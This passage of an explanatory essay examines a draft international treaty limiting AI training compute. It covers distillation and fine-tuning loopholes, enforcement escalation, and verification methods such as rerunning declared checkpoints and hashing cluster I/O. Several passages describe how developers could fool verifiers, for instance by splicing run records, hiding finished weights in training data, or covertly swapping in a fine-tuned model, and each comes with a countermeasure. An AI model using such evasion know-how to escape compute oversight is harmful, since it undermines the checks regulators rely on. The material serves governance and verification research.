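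The limit for a distilled student depends on its starting weights. A student that starts from random weights is a new model, so its developer could use up to 10^24 FLOP with approval. If the student has 7 billion weights, the developer could train it on 230 billion tokens of a teacher's answers without telling anyone. Under the draft, the teacher's own training doesn't count towards the student's limit, and the computation used to write the answers apparently doesn't either, since running a model isn't training it. Inspectors have more control above 10^22 FLOP, where they see the training data. The inspectorate could also keep distillation off the whitelist, because the draft lists data generation as a method of AI development.

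Disputes over such cases could escalate, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds a limit without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. States may respond to credible evidence of such an attempt with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes. Read literally, the presumption would apply to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning on an old model, which 1,000 H100s could finish in about 31 hours. The draft also sets no margin of error for FLOP estimates, whereas the European Commission allows 30 percent.

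An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can then rule on whether the state broke the treaty. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against itself.

### Rerunning declared training

Under Article VII, the inspectorate may require operators to declare what their chips are doing, and may rerun some of the declared work. The draft gives no procedure for this, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes one for training runs in general.

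The developer saves checkpoints at intervals and declares them together with the data and code. The verifier picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the declared training from the earlier one to see whether the result is close to the later one. The verifier does this on secure computers that let almost no information out. An approximate match is enough, because the random differences between honest runs were small compared with the signs of cheating in the few experiments so far.

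A dishonest developer might join the records of two different runs, so that only one interval between checkpoints is false. Random sampling would usually miss that interval. To catch it, the verifier can apply a test that takes little computation to every interval, such as checking that the weights never change abruptly. A developer might also submit a program that appears to train a model but copies in finished weights hidden in the data. To prevent this, the verifier can require a program structure in which the weights change only through the usual training calculations.

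Two of the strongest safeguards don't always work for fine-tuning. The verifier can require a new model to start from provably random weights, but a fine-tuned model starts from its base model, so the verifier could instead check the first checkpoint against the base model's weight hash. The verifier can also require a random order for the training data, which defeats any trick that depends on how the data is arranged. This works for ordinary fine-tuning, but in some reinforcement learning the model generates its training data as it goes, so nobody can shuffle the data in advance.

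Scale is a bigger obstacle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals with projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and cautions that small violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise. By the draft treaty's estimates, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^23 FLOP in under three hours, or about 0.4 percent of a month. To detect such a run by adding up the declared work, a verifier would have to account for more than 99.6 percent of the cluster's time. Power meters and similar sensors are unlikely to be that precise.

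The same paper suggests a check that would partly make up for the missing list of models. A verifier could require every model in large-scale use to have a declared training history. An inspector who found a derivative in use could then ask for the chain of runs leading back to its base model. The chain would be complete only if developers also declared the small runs that the draft treaty exempts.

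Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would make records of a model's use hard to falsify. It hashes the data that enter and leave a data centre and sends the verifier only the hashes. The verifier can later demand the data behind any hash and have the computation repeated in a secure facility. If a company had secretly replaced a declared model with a fine-tuned version, some of the repeated answers would differ from the recorded ones. When a share p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

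P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, a verifier would have a 96 percent chance of catching a model that answered differently on only one in 1,000 requests. Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem of repeating computations exactly to other researchers. They also don't address which workloads a treaty should allow, so their device could help enforce a rule on derivatives, but someone else would have to write that rule.

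Governments can't yet check even the simpler limits on training computation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that all three relied on developers' own figures. None had an independent way to confirm those figures or to rule out that a developer had avoided a threshold by distillation, fine-tuning or splitting up a run. NVIDIA's H100 chips already count their operations, but the counters are for debugging and were not designed to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

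### Objections to limits on computation

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a model can do directly. They use computation as a stand-in because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing finished models would come too late, since they want states to stop before a dangerous model exists.

Any fixed limit also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years from now 10^23 FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP today, so the post-training limit would allow almost as much improvement as the limit on new models does now. They propose restricting research into better training methods as well. The inspectorate's director could also change the limits immediately, but keeping a change beyond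 30 days would require the Executive Council's agreement.

They concede that sudden advances would be harder to handle. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress. They consider a similar advance in fine-tuning a major risk to the treaty because it might come with little warning.

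An old model can also improve without training, for example when someone finds a better way to prompt it. The draft deliberately leaves prompting out of its definition of AI methods, and the inspectorate would only track such improvements. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Once models can do that, limits on changing them would no longer be enough, and states would have to monitor what the models are doing. This prospect is one of the group's main reasons for wanting a treaty early.

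Others may object that the limits are too low. They would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows where the danger begins and that later models will do more with the same computation. They note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what navies already had and forced them to scrap dozens of large warships.

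Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that general performance improves significantly when further training reaches 14.4 percent of the original computation. For the 70-billion-weight model, that is 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP, nine times the draft's post-training limit. For a 7-billion-weight model with the same training data, it is 9.1 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the limit. On these rough figures, the limit would prevent substantial general improvement in large models but not in small ones, which is reasonable for a treaty aimed at the most capable AI.
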